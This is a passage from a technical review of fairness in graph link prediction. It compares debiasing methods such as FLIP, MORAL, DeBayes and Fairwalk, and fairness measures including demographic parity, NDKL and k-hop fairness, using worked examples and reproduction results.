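The first test covered three ordinary methods, which were node2vec, GCN and singular value decomposition, which computes vectors directly from the table of links. Marey and colleagues measured properties of every network, including homophily, how much the groups differed in number of links or closeness to everyone else, and the average distance between groups. They then trained random forests to predict each method's fairness from these measures. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in fairness between networks that the predictions account for.

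| Network type | $R^2$ for demographic parity | $R^2$ for equal opportunity | Share of $R^2$ from homophily alone, parity | Share of $R^2$ from homophily alone, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.93 | 93–97% | 89–95% |
| Friendships | 0.99 | 0.97 | 81–89% | 95–97% |
| Co-authorship | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93–0.96 | 83–95% | 97% |

Within each network type, measures of the network predicted fairness almost completely, with assortativity contributing most of the predictive power. The high $R^2$ is not very surprising, because networks of the same type differ only in group size, homophily and chance. Any measures that reveal group size and homophily will also predict whatever depends on them. The predictions would probably be less accurate for real networks, which vary in many more ways.

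The forests ranked neighbourhood diversity as the most important measure for predicting the GCN's parity in friendship networks, although homophily alone reached 89 per cent of the full $R^2$. The two measures evidently carry much of the same information, so the ranking is weak evidence of which one causes the unfairness.

### FLIP and the other fairness methods

The second test covered six fairness methods: DeBayes, CrossWalk, UGE, FLIP, FairAdj and MORAL. Earlier sections describe the first three. FairAdj, from *On Dyadic Fairness*, adjusts the weights of a network's existing links. MORAL, introduced in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2026), trains separate link predictors for different types of pair and then corrects their results. The study did not include Fairwalk or Bose and Hamilton's filters, so CrossWalk has to represent fair random walks and FLIP has to represent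 adversarial training.

In *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020) built FLIP, which trains DeepWalk's vectors together with a link predictor and a discriminator. The discriminator guesses from two people's vectors whether they belong to the same group, and training adjusts the vectors so that they predict links well and the discriminator fails.

Bose and Hamilton's discriminators guess one person's attribute from one vector. Masrour and colleagues argue that hiding each person's attribute may not stop a program from favouring same-group links. But with two equally large groups and pairs drawn at random, perfect success at either task requires the same thing. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the distributions of the two groups' vectors, same-group and cross-group pairs differ in density at the vectors $x$ and $y$ by

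$$\tfrac12\big(p_A(x)-p_B(x)\big)\big(p_A(y)-p_B(y)\big).$$

This is zero for every pair of vectors only if the two distributions are identical. Any advantage of FLIP must therefore come from something else, such as its training sample, half of which is linked pairs, or its jointly trained link predictor. The discriminator also does not treat linked and unlinked pairs separately, so FLIP does not directly optimize for equal opportunity.

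FLIP's own experiments showed that results depend on the network. Masrour and colleagues measured segregation by modularity, which is how far the number of same-group links exceeds the number expected from the nodes' degrees. On the smaller Facebook network, modularity fell by 35 per cent with FLIP's predicted links and by 9 per cent with DeepWalk's, but FLIP's AUC was 0.86 against DeepWalk's 0.95. On a Google+ network, modularity fell by 21 per cent with FLIP and 17 per cent with DeepWalk, and FLIP had the higher AUC, 0.86 against 0.77.

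A much simpler method, which scores each pair of nodes by the product of their degrees, had more varied results. It reduced modularity by 46 per cent on Facebook, more than FLIP did, but nearly quadrupled it on Google+. Masrour and colleagues praise this method for balancing accuracy and fairness but do not explain why it had opposite effects on the two networks.

### Fairness varied more than accuracy

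Across the 256 networks of each type, every fairness method varied far more in fairness than in accuracy. Marey and colleagues conclude that slight changes in a network's structure can lead to very different fairness results.

The pattern is real, but part of it comes from how accuracy and fairness are measured. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1 on every network, while its parity gap depends on homophily. In the example network, the gap would be 0.0005 if everyone had 5 friends in each group, and 0.101 if all 10 friends belonged to a person's own group. The generated networks also differ widely in homophily by design. A fairness result from one network is still a poor guide to another, even if accuracy barely changes.

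### Possible reasons for the differences

No method did best on every type of network. In the blog-like networks, DeBayes, MORAL and FLIP were more accurate and closer to parity than the random-walk methods. In the friendship networks, FLIP and CrossWalk had the best fairness results, but FLIP lost AUC and CrossWalk placed fewer real links among its top ten suggestions. In the co-authorship networks, DeBayes improved parity and equal opportunity, while FairAdj and MORAL lost accuracy.

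These are the measurements. The reasons that Marey and colleagues give for them are interpretations, which they infer from how the methods work:

- In the blog-like networks, walks get trapped around hubs on one side and so provide little information about links to the other. DeBayes avoids this by giving hubs less weight, MORAL by learning cross-group links separately, and FLIP by hiding community membership.
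- In the co-authorship networks, the two groups are far apart on average, so walks carry little information between them. DeBayes does well because it changes its degree prior for prediction and leaves the network intact.
- The friendship networks have no single dominant source of bias, so the conflict between accuracy and fairness is weaker there, though it does not disappear.

The first explanation is only partly convincing. With an assortativity of 0.82 and groups of equal size, about 9 per cent of links connect the two groups, so a walk takes 11 steps on average to cross. This is longer than the usual window of ten places, so walks would provide little information about the other group even without hubs. FLIP also learns from ordinary DeepWalk walks, so the walks alone cannot explain why it did well and other methods did not.

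The explanation for DeBayes is harder to reconcile with how the method works. DeBayes drops the group counts for prediction but keeps the degrees, so hubs still get higher scores. Dropping the group counts is a simpler explanation for better parity, and it would apply to both types of network. Running DeBayes with and without degrees in its priors would show how much the degrees matter.

Hubs may also inflate DeBayes's accuracy. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, found that the usual way of choosing test pairs favours methods that rely heavily on degree. A hub appears in many links but is no more likely than anyone else to be in a randomly drawn pair. Suppose 20 of 200 people have 37 links each and the other 180 have 7 each. The hubs are 10 per cent of the people but account for 37 per cent of link ends. If people link in proportion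 to their degrees, scoring each pair only by its number of hubs gives an AUC of about 0.73. Such a test would therefore favour DeBayes, which has a degree prior, in any network with large hubs. FLIP and MORAL have no degree prior, so this cannot explain their results.

### Differences that remain when homophily is constant

Networks with the same homophily can differ greatly in how evenly outside friendships are spread between groups. In the example network, everyone has 10 friends, 2 of them outside their own group, and assortativity is 0.6. If the groups instead had 150 and 50 members, with 1 outside friend for each member of the larger group and 3 for each member of the smaller one, assortativity would still be 0.6.

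Marey and colleagues measure the diversity of a neighbourhood on a scale from 0 (all neighbours belong to one group) to 1 (neighbours are evenly divided between groups). Everyone in the original network scores 0.4. In the unequal network, members of the larger group score 0.2 and members of the smaller group 0.6.

The third test examined this and two other differences: whether hubs are concentrated in one group, and how unevenly random walks carry information within and between groups. The researchers converted each measure and each fairness result to ranks, subtracted what a linear fit on the assortativity ranks predicted, and checked whether the remainders still correlated. Several methods ran on every network, so their results are not independent. The significance test therefore shuffled whole networks instead of single results.

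All three differences still correlated with parity. Networks with greater inequality between groups had worse parity whichever method predicted the links. For equal opportunity, the correlations were positive for some methods and network types and negative for others.

This shows that homophily is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show which of the three differences matters. The generator has only two settings here, group size and homophily, so much of what remains after accounting for homophily comes from group size. As the example shows, unequal sizes alone change neighbourhood diversity, so all three measures may partly be proxies for group size. Marey and colleagues acknowledge that a causal conclusion would need further assumptions and methods.

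There is some evidence from real networks that direct links don't capture all the differences between groups. In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey and colleagues compared the groups that people can reach at different distances. The differences were largest among direct neighbours in every network they present, but the political blogs also had a substantial difference at four steps, which neither assortativity nor DeBayes's counts of direct neighbours would detect.

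### What embeddings lose about small and sparse groups

Group size and density can also affect fairness through the embedding itself. Chuang and Chaintreau (2026), in *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings*, studied a model with two groups in which nodes link with probability $p$ within the larger group, $r$ within the smaller one and $q$ between them. The program learns one vector per node and predicts a link by applying a sigmoid to the dot product of two vectors.

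In a very large network of this kind, the best vectors give all pairs within a group the same score, which is the dot product of a vector with itself. That product cannot be negative, so the predicted probability is at least one half. Most social networks are much sparser. The usual explanation for lost information is that the vectors have too few dimensions, but here more dimensions do not help. Chuang and Chaintreau found three outcomes:

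1. If both groups are very dense and $q$ is close enough to one half, the vectors preserve all three probabilities.
2. If the network is sparse and links between groups are common enough, all vectors become zero and no information remains. For two equally dense groups, this happens when cross-group links are at least as likely as same-group ones.
3. Otherwise, the vectors reveal who belongs to which group but not how dense the groups are. Most real networks are in this category.

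The example network falls into the third category. Solving the equations for its two link probabilities, 0.081 and 0.020, gives predictions of 0.530 and 0.470. The gap stays at about 0.061, but the ratio falls from about 4 to about 1.1. A network in which everyone had 6 friends in their own group and none in the other would produce practically the same vectors, so the embedding cannot be used to tell moderate segregation from complete segregation.

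When groups differ in size, the errors are also unequal. In Chuang and Chaintreau's example, two unconnected groups contain 70 and 30 per cent of the nodes, and each has a tenth of its possible links. The equations give a predicted link probability of about 0.52 within the larger group and 0.59 within the smaller one. The larger group contains over five times as many pairs, most of them unlinked, so training reduces the total error most by keeping that group's scores down. Any program that ranks pairs by dot product would put the smaller group's pairs first, although both groups are equally dense.

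Sparsity has the same effect on a group as small size. If a small group is also the denser one, the two effects oppose each other, and either can be stronger. The group whose density the embedding distorts most therefore gets too many predicted links among its own members. Chuang and Chaintreau note that this could reduce inequality in the number of links or add errors, depending on the goal. Extra suggestions within a minority would not help a service that wants to connect groups.

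They tested the theory on friendship networks from 100 American universities, using students due to graduate in 2005 and 2008. They trained six-dimensional embeddings and compared how much the embeddings' predictions exaggerated each group's density. The predictions consistently exaggerated density more for smaller and sparser groups. The difference between groups correlated strongly with the difference predicted by the theory, which uses only the group sizes and three average densities.

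Like the theory, the experiment used simplified training that samples nodes at random instead of taking walks. Chuang and Chaintreau leave open whether the results apply to DeepWalk and node2vec, or to programs that train a second vector for each node to use when it is a companion. With a second vector, a same-group score is no longer a vector's product with itself, so it can be negative.

They tested no debiasing method. Fairwalk and CrossWalk change the walks, but neither has a mechanism to restore the lost densities. *FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rebalances same-group and cross-group links before training, but this does not address unequal errors between a large and a small group. UGE's penalty and a successful adversarial filter would push the scores of all group combinations together. This would remove the exaggerated difference without recovering the true densities.

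DeBayes is the most promising of these methods for preventing the unequal errors, because its formula uses distances and a prior instead of dot products, so even two people with identical vectors can have a low predicted probability of a link. But the prior it uses for prediction leaves out the density within each group, and whether the method prevents these errors is untested.

A more direct repair is to change the dot product so that some dimensions count negatively, which allows a vector's product with itself to be negative. Chuang and Chaintreau cite an earlier proof that this avoids the loss of information. The change would make the embedding more accurate but not fairer by the standard of parity. In the example network, the predictions would return to 0.081 and 0.020, and the gap would still be 0.061.

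## What parity between pairs of groups leaves out

Most comparisons so far judged methods by the parity gap between same-group and cross-group pairs. Recent critics object that this gap combines groups that may fare very differently, and that it doesn't reflect the order of recommendations or how far apart two people already are. These objections are largely right, but the two measures proposed instead also have serious weaknesses. One uses the existing network as its standard of fairness, and the other can still fail to account for isolated people.

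### A small group inside a large average

A network with one group of 150 people and one of 50 has 11,175 possible pairs within the larger group, 1,225 within the smaller one and 7,500 between them. If a service recommends 124 same-group pairs and 75 cross-group pairs, it recommends 1 per cent of each kind, and the parity gap is zero. The gap stays at zero even if all 124 same-group pairs are in the larger group and the service never introduces two members of the smaller group to each other.

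Mattos and colleagues argue that such omissions can accumulate over many rounds of recommendations until they hold a whole group back. They want fairness measured separately for every combination of groups.

This objection applies to pooling, not to demographic parity itself. In this example, Buyl and De Bie's measure, the largest gap between combinations, would be 0.011. A gap that small could be overlooked, even though the rate is 1.1 per cent for pairs within the larger group and zero for pairs within the smaller one.

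### The top of the list

Users pay most attention to the first few recommendations, but average scores do not reflect this. Suppose a service makes ten recommendations in the example network and scores them all between 0.90 and 0.91. The average scores of any two combinations then differ by at most 0.01, whichever pairs come first.

Mattos and colleagues therefore use NDKL (normalized discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure first developed for ranking job candidates at LinkedIn. It compares the mix of pairs at the top of a list with a target mix $\pi$, which they set to each combination's share of the links in the original network. Let $\hat\pi_k$ be the mix among the first $k$ recommendations. For a list of length $K$,

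$$\mathrm{NDKL}=\frac1Z\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\sum_j\hat\pi_{k,j}\ln\frac{\hat\pi_{k,j}}{\pi_j},\qquad Z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}.$$

The inner sum is zero when the first $k$ recommendations match the target exactly. The weight is 1 at the first position, 0.63 at the second and 0.29 at the tenth, so departures from the target near the top count most.

In the example network, 40 per cent of links are within group A, 40 per cent are within group B and 20 per cent are mixed. The table uses the same weights to estimate how much attention mixed pairs receive in each of three lists of ten.

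| Order of recommendations | Mixed pairs' share of attention | NDKL |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, mixed, A, B, A, B, mixed, A, B | 18% | 0.25 |
| Four from A, four from B, two mixed | 13% | 0.61 |
| Ten from A | 0% | 0.92 |

The top two lists contain the same number of pairs of each kind and differ only in order. NDKL cannot reach zero even for the best order, because the first place can hold only one kind of pair. In a list of 1,000, the first few places matter much less, and the lowest possible value here is about 0.01.

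### What NDKL rewards

The choice of target matters more than the formula. In the example network, a list with 80 per cent same-group pairs can have an NDKL close to zero, the best score, because it reproduces the existing imbalance. In a list of 1,000 that satisfies demographic parity, about half the pairs would be cross-group. Spreading these pairs evenly through the list would give an NDKL above 0.2. The service could reduce this to about 0.04 by moving the surplus cross-group pairs to the end, where users are least likely to see them. If a network has no cross-group links, a single cross-group recommendation makes NDKL infinite.

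A low NDKL therefore means that a recommender has not amplified the network's imbalance, but it cannot show that the recommender has reduced that imbalance, which is what Fairwalk and UGE try to do. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* acknowledges this, calling the target "a non-amplification objective, not a corrective one".

NDKL also barely increases when a list leaves out a small combination entirely, as in the opening example, although it increases sharply when a list has too many pairs of a rare kind. In Credit, one of the networks that Mattos and colleagues use, 86 per cent of links are within one age group, 12 per cent are mixed and 2 per cent are within the other group. A long list that leaves out the smallest combination but otherwise matches the target has an NDKL of $\ln(1/0.98)=0.02$, while a list of only mixed pairs has an NDKL of 2.12.

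### How MORAL builds a ranking

MORAL, the method that Mattos and colleagues propose, changes the order of recommendations after training. For two groups it works as follows:

1. It trains three separate link predictors, one for each combination of groups, on links of that combination only.
2. Each predictor ranks its own candidate pairs.
3. For the next place in the final list, the program looks at the best remaining pair from each ranking.
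4. It calculates how far the mix so far would be from the target after adding each of these pairs, and adds the one that brings the mix closest.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the list is full.

For the example network, this produces the order in the top row of the table above.

Mattos and colleagues train separate predictors partly because a single graph neural network may not distinguish the combinations of groups. If two people from different groups have similar surroundings from a third person's position, the network gives them almost the same vector. This argument does not apply to Fairwalk or DeBayes, which learn a separate vector for each node.

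The target alone determines the order of group combinations, unless one combination's ranking runs out of candidates. The scores only determine which pair fills each place. MORAL would therefore achieve the same NDKL with random scores, so its low values are no evidence that its predictors are fair. They show only that the re-ranking step works as designed. The quality of the recommendations has to be measured separately, using precision.

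### The results and their reproduction

Mattos and colleagues tested MORAL on six networks against methods including UGE and Fairwalk. The Amsterdam team later re-ran MORAL, Fairwalk, FairAdj and the older re-ranking method DetConstSort, but not UGE. Each table entry gives the NDKL of the first 1,000 recommendations and their precision, the share that are real links.

| Network | UGE, original | Fairwalk, original | MORAL, original | Fairwalk, re-run | MORAL, re-run |
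|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.06 / 0.96 | 0.04 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.97 |
| Credit | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| German credit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.94 | 0.03 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.95 |
| NBA players | 0.07 / 0.58 | 0.06 / 0.55 | 0.02 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.53 | 0.01 / 0.75 |
| Pokec-n | 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
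| Pokec-z | 0.06 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

In the original experiments, MORAL had a lower NDKL than UGE and Fairwalk on all six networks, usually with similar or better precision. The measures disagreed most clearly for Graphair, which had a parity gap of 0.00 on Credit but an NDKL of 0.67.

The Amsterdam team upheld the main claims that parity can hide differences between combinations of groups, that NDKL detects them, and that MORAL reduces them with little loss of precision. However, they first had to correct the code, which computed the target from the groups of individual people instead of pairs and measured the parity gap using the group at only one end of each pair. The published code also lacked the NDKL calculation and the data-splitting procedure. For Pokec, the original text, tables and code were inconsistent about whether the sensitive attribute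 was gender or region, and the team chose gender. The original and re-run figures are therefore not directly comparable, and UGE's poor result on Credit remains unconfirmed.

Some of MORAL's advantage disappeared in the re-run. DetConstSort originally scored a precision of 0.00 on Facebook and Credit. When applied to MORAL's predictors, it matched MORAL's precision to two decimals on every network, with an NDKL between 0.01 and 0.03. On German credit, FairAdj equalled MORAL's NDKL of 0.01 and had higher precision (0.99 against 0.95).

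Fairwalk did better in the re-run than its place behind MORAL suggests. The team drew unlinked test pairs in the same proportions as the links, so even a random order would roughly match the target. On Facebook, a random order would have an NDKL of about 0.02, the same as Fairwalk's, so Fairwalk's ranking favoured no combination much more than chance would. But a low NDKL is easier to achieve in this test than in a real service, where the mix of candidates can be very different.

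The team also used a second measure, attention-weighted rank fairness, which compares each combination's total share of attention with the target and adds up the differences. Fairwalk scored between 0.01 and 0.08, and MORAL at most 0.003. A score of 0.08 means that about 4 per cent of attention went to the wrong combinations, which is a small departure in practice. This measure uses the same target as NDKL, so it cannot show whether the target is fair.

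Their evidence against parity is also weaker than it looks. They compared the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs only within the top 1,000, where all scores tend to be high. By this measure, a list of 999 same-group pairs and one cross-group pair has no parity gap if all the scores are equal. Measuring parity over all possible pairs would reveal such an imbalance.

MORAL requires more computation as the number of groups grows. Ten age groups need 55 predictors, one for each combination. On Credit, precision stayed at 0.97 or above with ten groups, but NDKL rose. In tests on artificial networks, precision tended to fall as homophily increased, because some predictors had fewer links to learn from.

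### Parity that misses isolated people

Neither separate combinations nor a better order ensures that recommendations reach people with no contact outside their group. In the variant of the example network, half of each group has friends only in their own group. Suppose a service scores 800 existing same-group friendships and 808 cross-group pairs as 1, and all other pairs as 0. The rate is then 8.1 per cent for both kinds of pair, so parity holds. But all 808 cross-group pairs could be between the mixed halves of the two groups, which would give each mixed person about 16 cross-group links or recommendations and each isolated person none.

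Marey and colleagues expect ordinary parity methods to produce this pattern, because the likeliest cross-group links are where the groups already mix. Their alternative, k-hop fairness, considers only pairs at a fixed distance: one hop for direct neighbours, two for friends of friends, and so on. Let $N^{(k)}(u)$ be the people exactly $k$ hops from $u$. The exposure of $u$ to group $s$ at that distance is

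$$f_s^{(k)}(u)=\frac{1}{|N^{(k)}(u)|}\sum_{v\in N^{(k)}(u)\cap V_s}P_{uv}.$$

Averaging this over the members of group $a$ who have anyone at that distance gives $\phi^{(k)}_{a\to s}$. The k-hop gap is the largest difference between two groups in their exposure to the same group:

$$\mathrm{NF}^{(k)}=\max_s\max_{a\neq b}\left|\phi^{(k)}_{a\to s}-\phi^{(k)}_{b\to s}\right|.$$

This is a stricter standard than equal scores. In the original example network, about 64 per cent of a person's friends of friends are in their own group. If a program scores all of them 0.5, group A's exposure to group A is 0.32 and group B's exposure to group A is 0.18, a gap of 0.14. To close that gap, the program would have to score cross-group friends of friends about 1.8 times as high as same-group ones.

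The stricter standard prevents methods from looking fair just because their scores are nearly random. On Citeseer, UGE's nearly random scores had no parity gap, but under the stricter standard they had gaps of 0.30 at one hop and 0.26 at two. The table gives the gaps for the political blogs.

| Method | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Fairwalk | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| CrossWalk | 0.52 | 0.29 |
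| DeBayes | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| UGE | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| GCN | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| GCN, corrected at one hop | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| GCN, corrected at two hops | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Fairwalk's parity gap is 60 per cent smaller than node2vec's, but its two-hop gap is 23 per cent smaller. CrossWalk's results are similar. DeBayes has a smaller gap than node2vec at one hop and a larger one at two, though the benchmark may have scored its vectors without the oblivious prior.

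Scores closer to 0.5 can again explain much of the improvement. UGE's gaps are roughly what scoring every pair 0.5 would give. Moving node2vec's scores 60 per cent of the way to 0.5, as in the earlier calculation for parity, would give gaps of about 0.52 and 0.29, the same as CrossWalk's.

K-hop fairness doesn't fully solve the problem of isolated people either, because it averages over everyone in a group. In the variant network, a program could close the two-hop gap by scoring same-group friends of friends at about 0.24 and cross-group friends of friends at 1 for mixed people and 0 for isolated people. To detect this, an analyst would need to look at how exposure varies within each group as well as at the average.

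### The cost of correcting predictions

Marey and colleagues also provide a method to reduce the gap after training. It adjusts only the scores of pairs at the chosen distance, with a penalty for moving them far from their original values.

At one hop, this cut the GCN's gap on the political blogs from 0.56 to 0.10 without changing its AUC of 0.89, because the method adjusts only links from the training data. A service would not recommend those links, since they already exist, so the correction improves the measure without changing the recommendations.

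At two hops, the gap fell from 0.29 to 0.04, but AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.61 and the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.09 to 0.40. Friends of friends are often friends themselves, so many of the adjusted pairs were held-out links that the program was supposed to find.

The loss in AUC varied widely between networks. With the GCN, the AUC did not change on Facebook, but it fell by 0.07 on Pokec, 0.13 on Citeseer and 0.25 on the synthetic network. On the last two, the AUC ended at about 0.50, no better than guessing. Correcting node2vec instead lowered the AUC by only 0.02 on both Pokec and Citeseer, so the loss also depends on the original predictor.

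Corrections at greater distances reduce accuracy less, but fewer of the people concerned are likely to connect. At four hops on the blogs, the gap fell from 0.22 to 0.04 and the AUC from 0.89 to 0.88, while the parity gap rose from 0.20 to 0.25. An analyst therefore has to decide which distances matter before correcting any of them.

### In defence of the older measures

Demographic parity is simpler to use because it needs only scores and group labels and gives one number. NDKL also needs a target mix, a list length and assumptions about attention. K-hop fairness gives a separate number for each distance and requires the shortest paths between people, which take a lot of computation to find in large networks.

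The legal idea of disparate impact is also easier to relate to parity than to a match with the existing mix of links. Li and colleagues present dyadic fairness as a way to study disparate impact in networks, and Rahman and colleagues use parity for the same purpose. The connection is looser for links than for jobs or loans, because discrimination harms people and parity here compares only pairs.

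Parity over all pairs also has the advantage of needing no cut-off, whereas NDKL depends heavily on one. In the original experiments on Facebook, Fairwalk's NDKL was 0.35 for the first 100 recommendations and 0.06 for the first 1,000. Those lists also ranked pairs from the whole network together, whereas each user of a real service sees their own list. Pokec-n has 66,569 users, and 1,000 pairs can include at most 2,000 of them, so the experiments do not show what the other 97 per cent would see.

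A sensible compromise is to keep parity but report the rate for every combination of groups, both over all pairs and among the recommendations users see. This would address pooling and much of the ranking problem without treating the existing network as the ideal. It would still need a separate check for isolated people.

### Adapting the debiasing methods

Each main method is closer to some of these aims than to others. The table lists ways one might adapt the methods, based on how they work and not on experimental results.

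| Method | Closest aim | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | Balanced exposure among direct neighbours | Choose groups according to a target mix instead of with equal chances |
| CrossWalk | Contact for people far from other groups | Match the length of its short walks to the distance of interest |
| UGE | Equal rates for every combination | Apply its penalty separately to pairs at each distance |
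| Adversarial filters | Equal rates above any score cut-off | Give the discriminator pairs of vectors and the distance between the nodes |
| DeBayes | A chosen link rate for each combination | Replace the oblivious prior with one that has the desired rates |

A service that wants a target mix of group pairs in a ranked list may not need to change the embedding. It could rank the candidate pairs in each combination of groups by their Fairwalk or DeBayes scores, then merge the rankings as MORAL does. With the same target and enough candidates, every embedding would produce the same NDKL, so the choice between them would depend on how well they rank pairs within each combination. The service could also use MORAL's re-ranking to reduce segregation by setting a target with more cross-group links than the existing network has.
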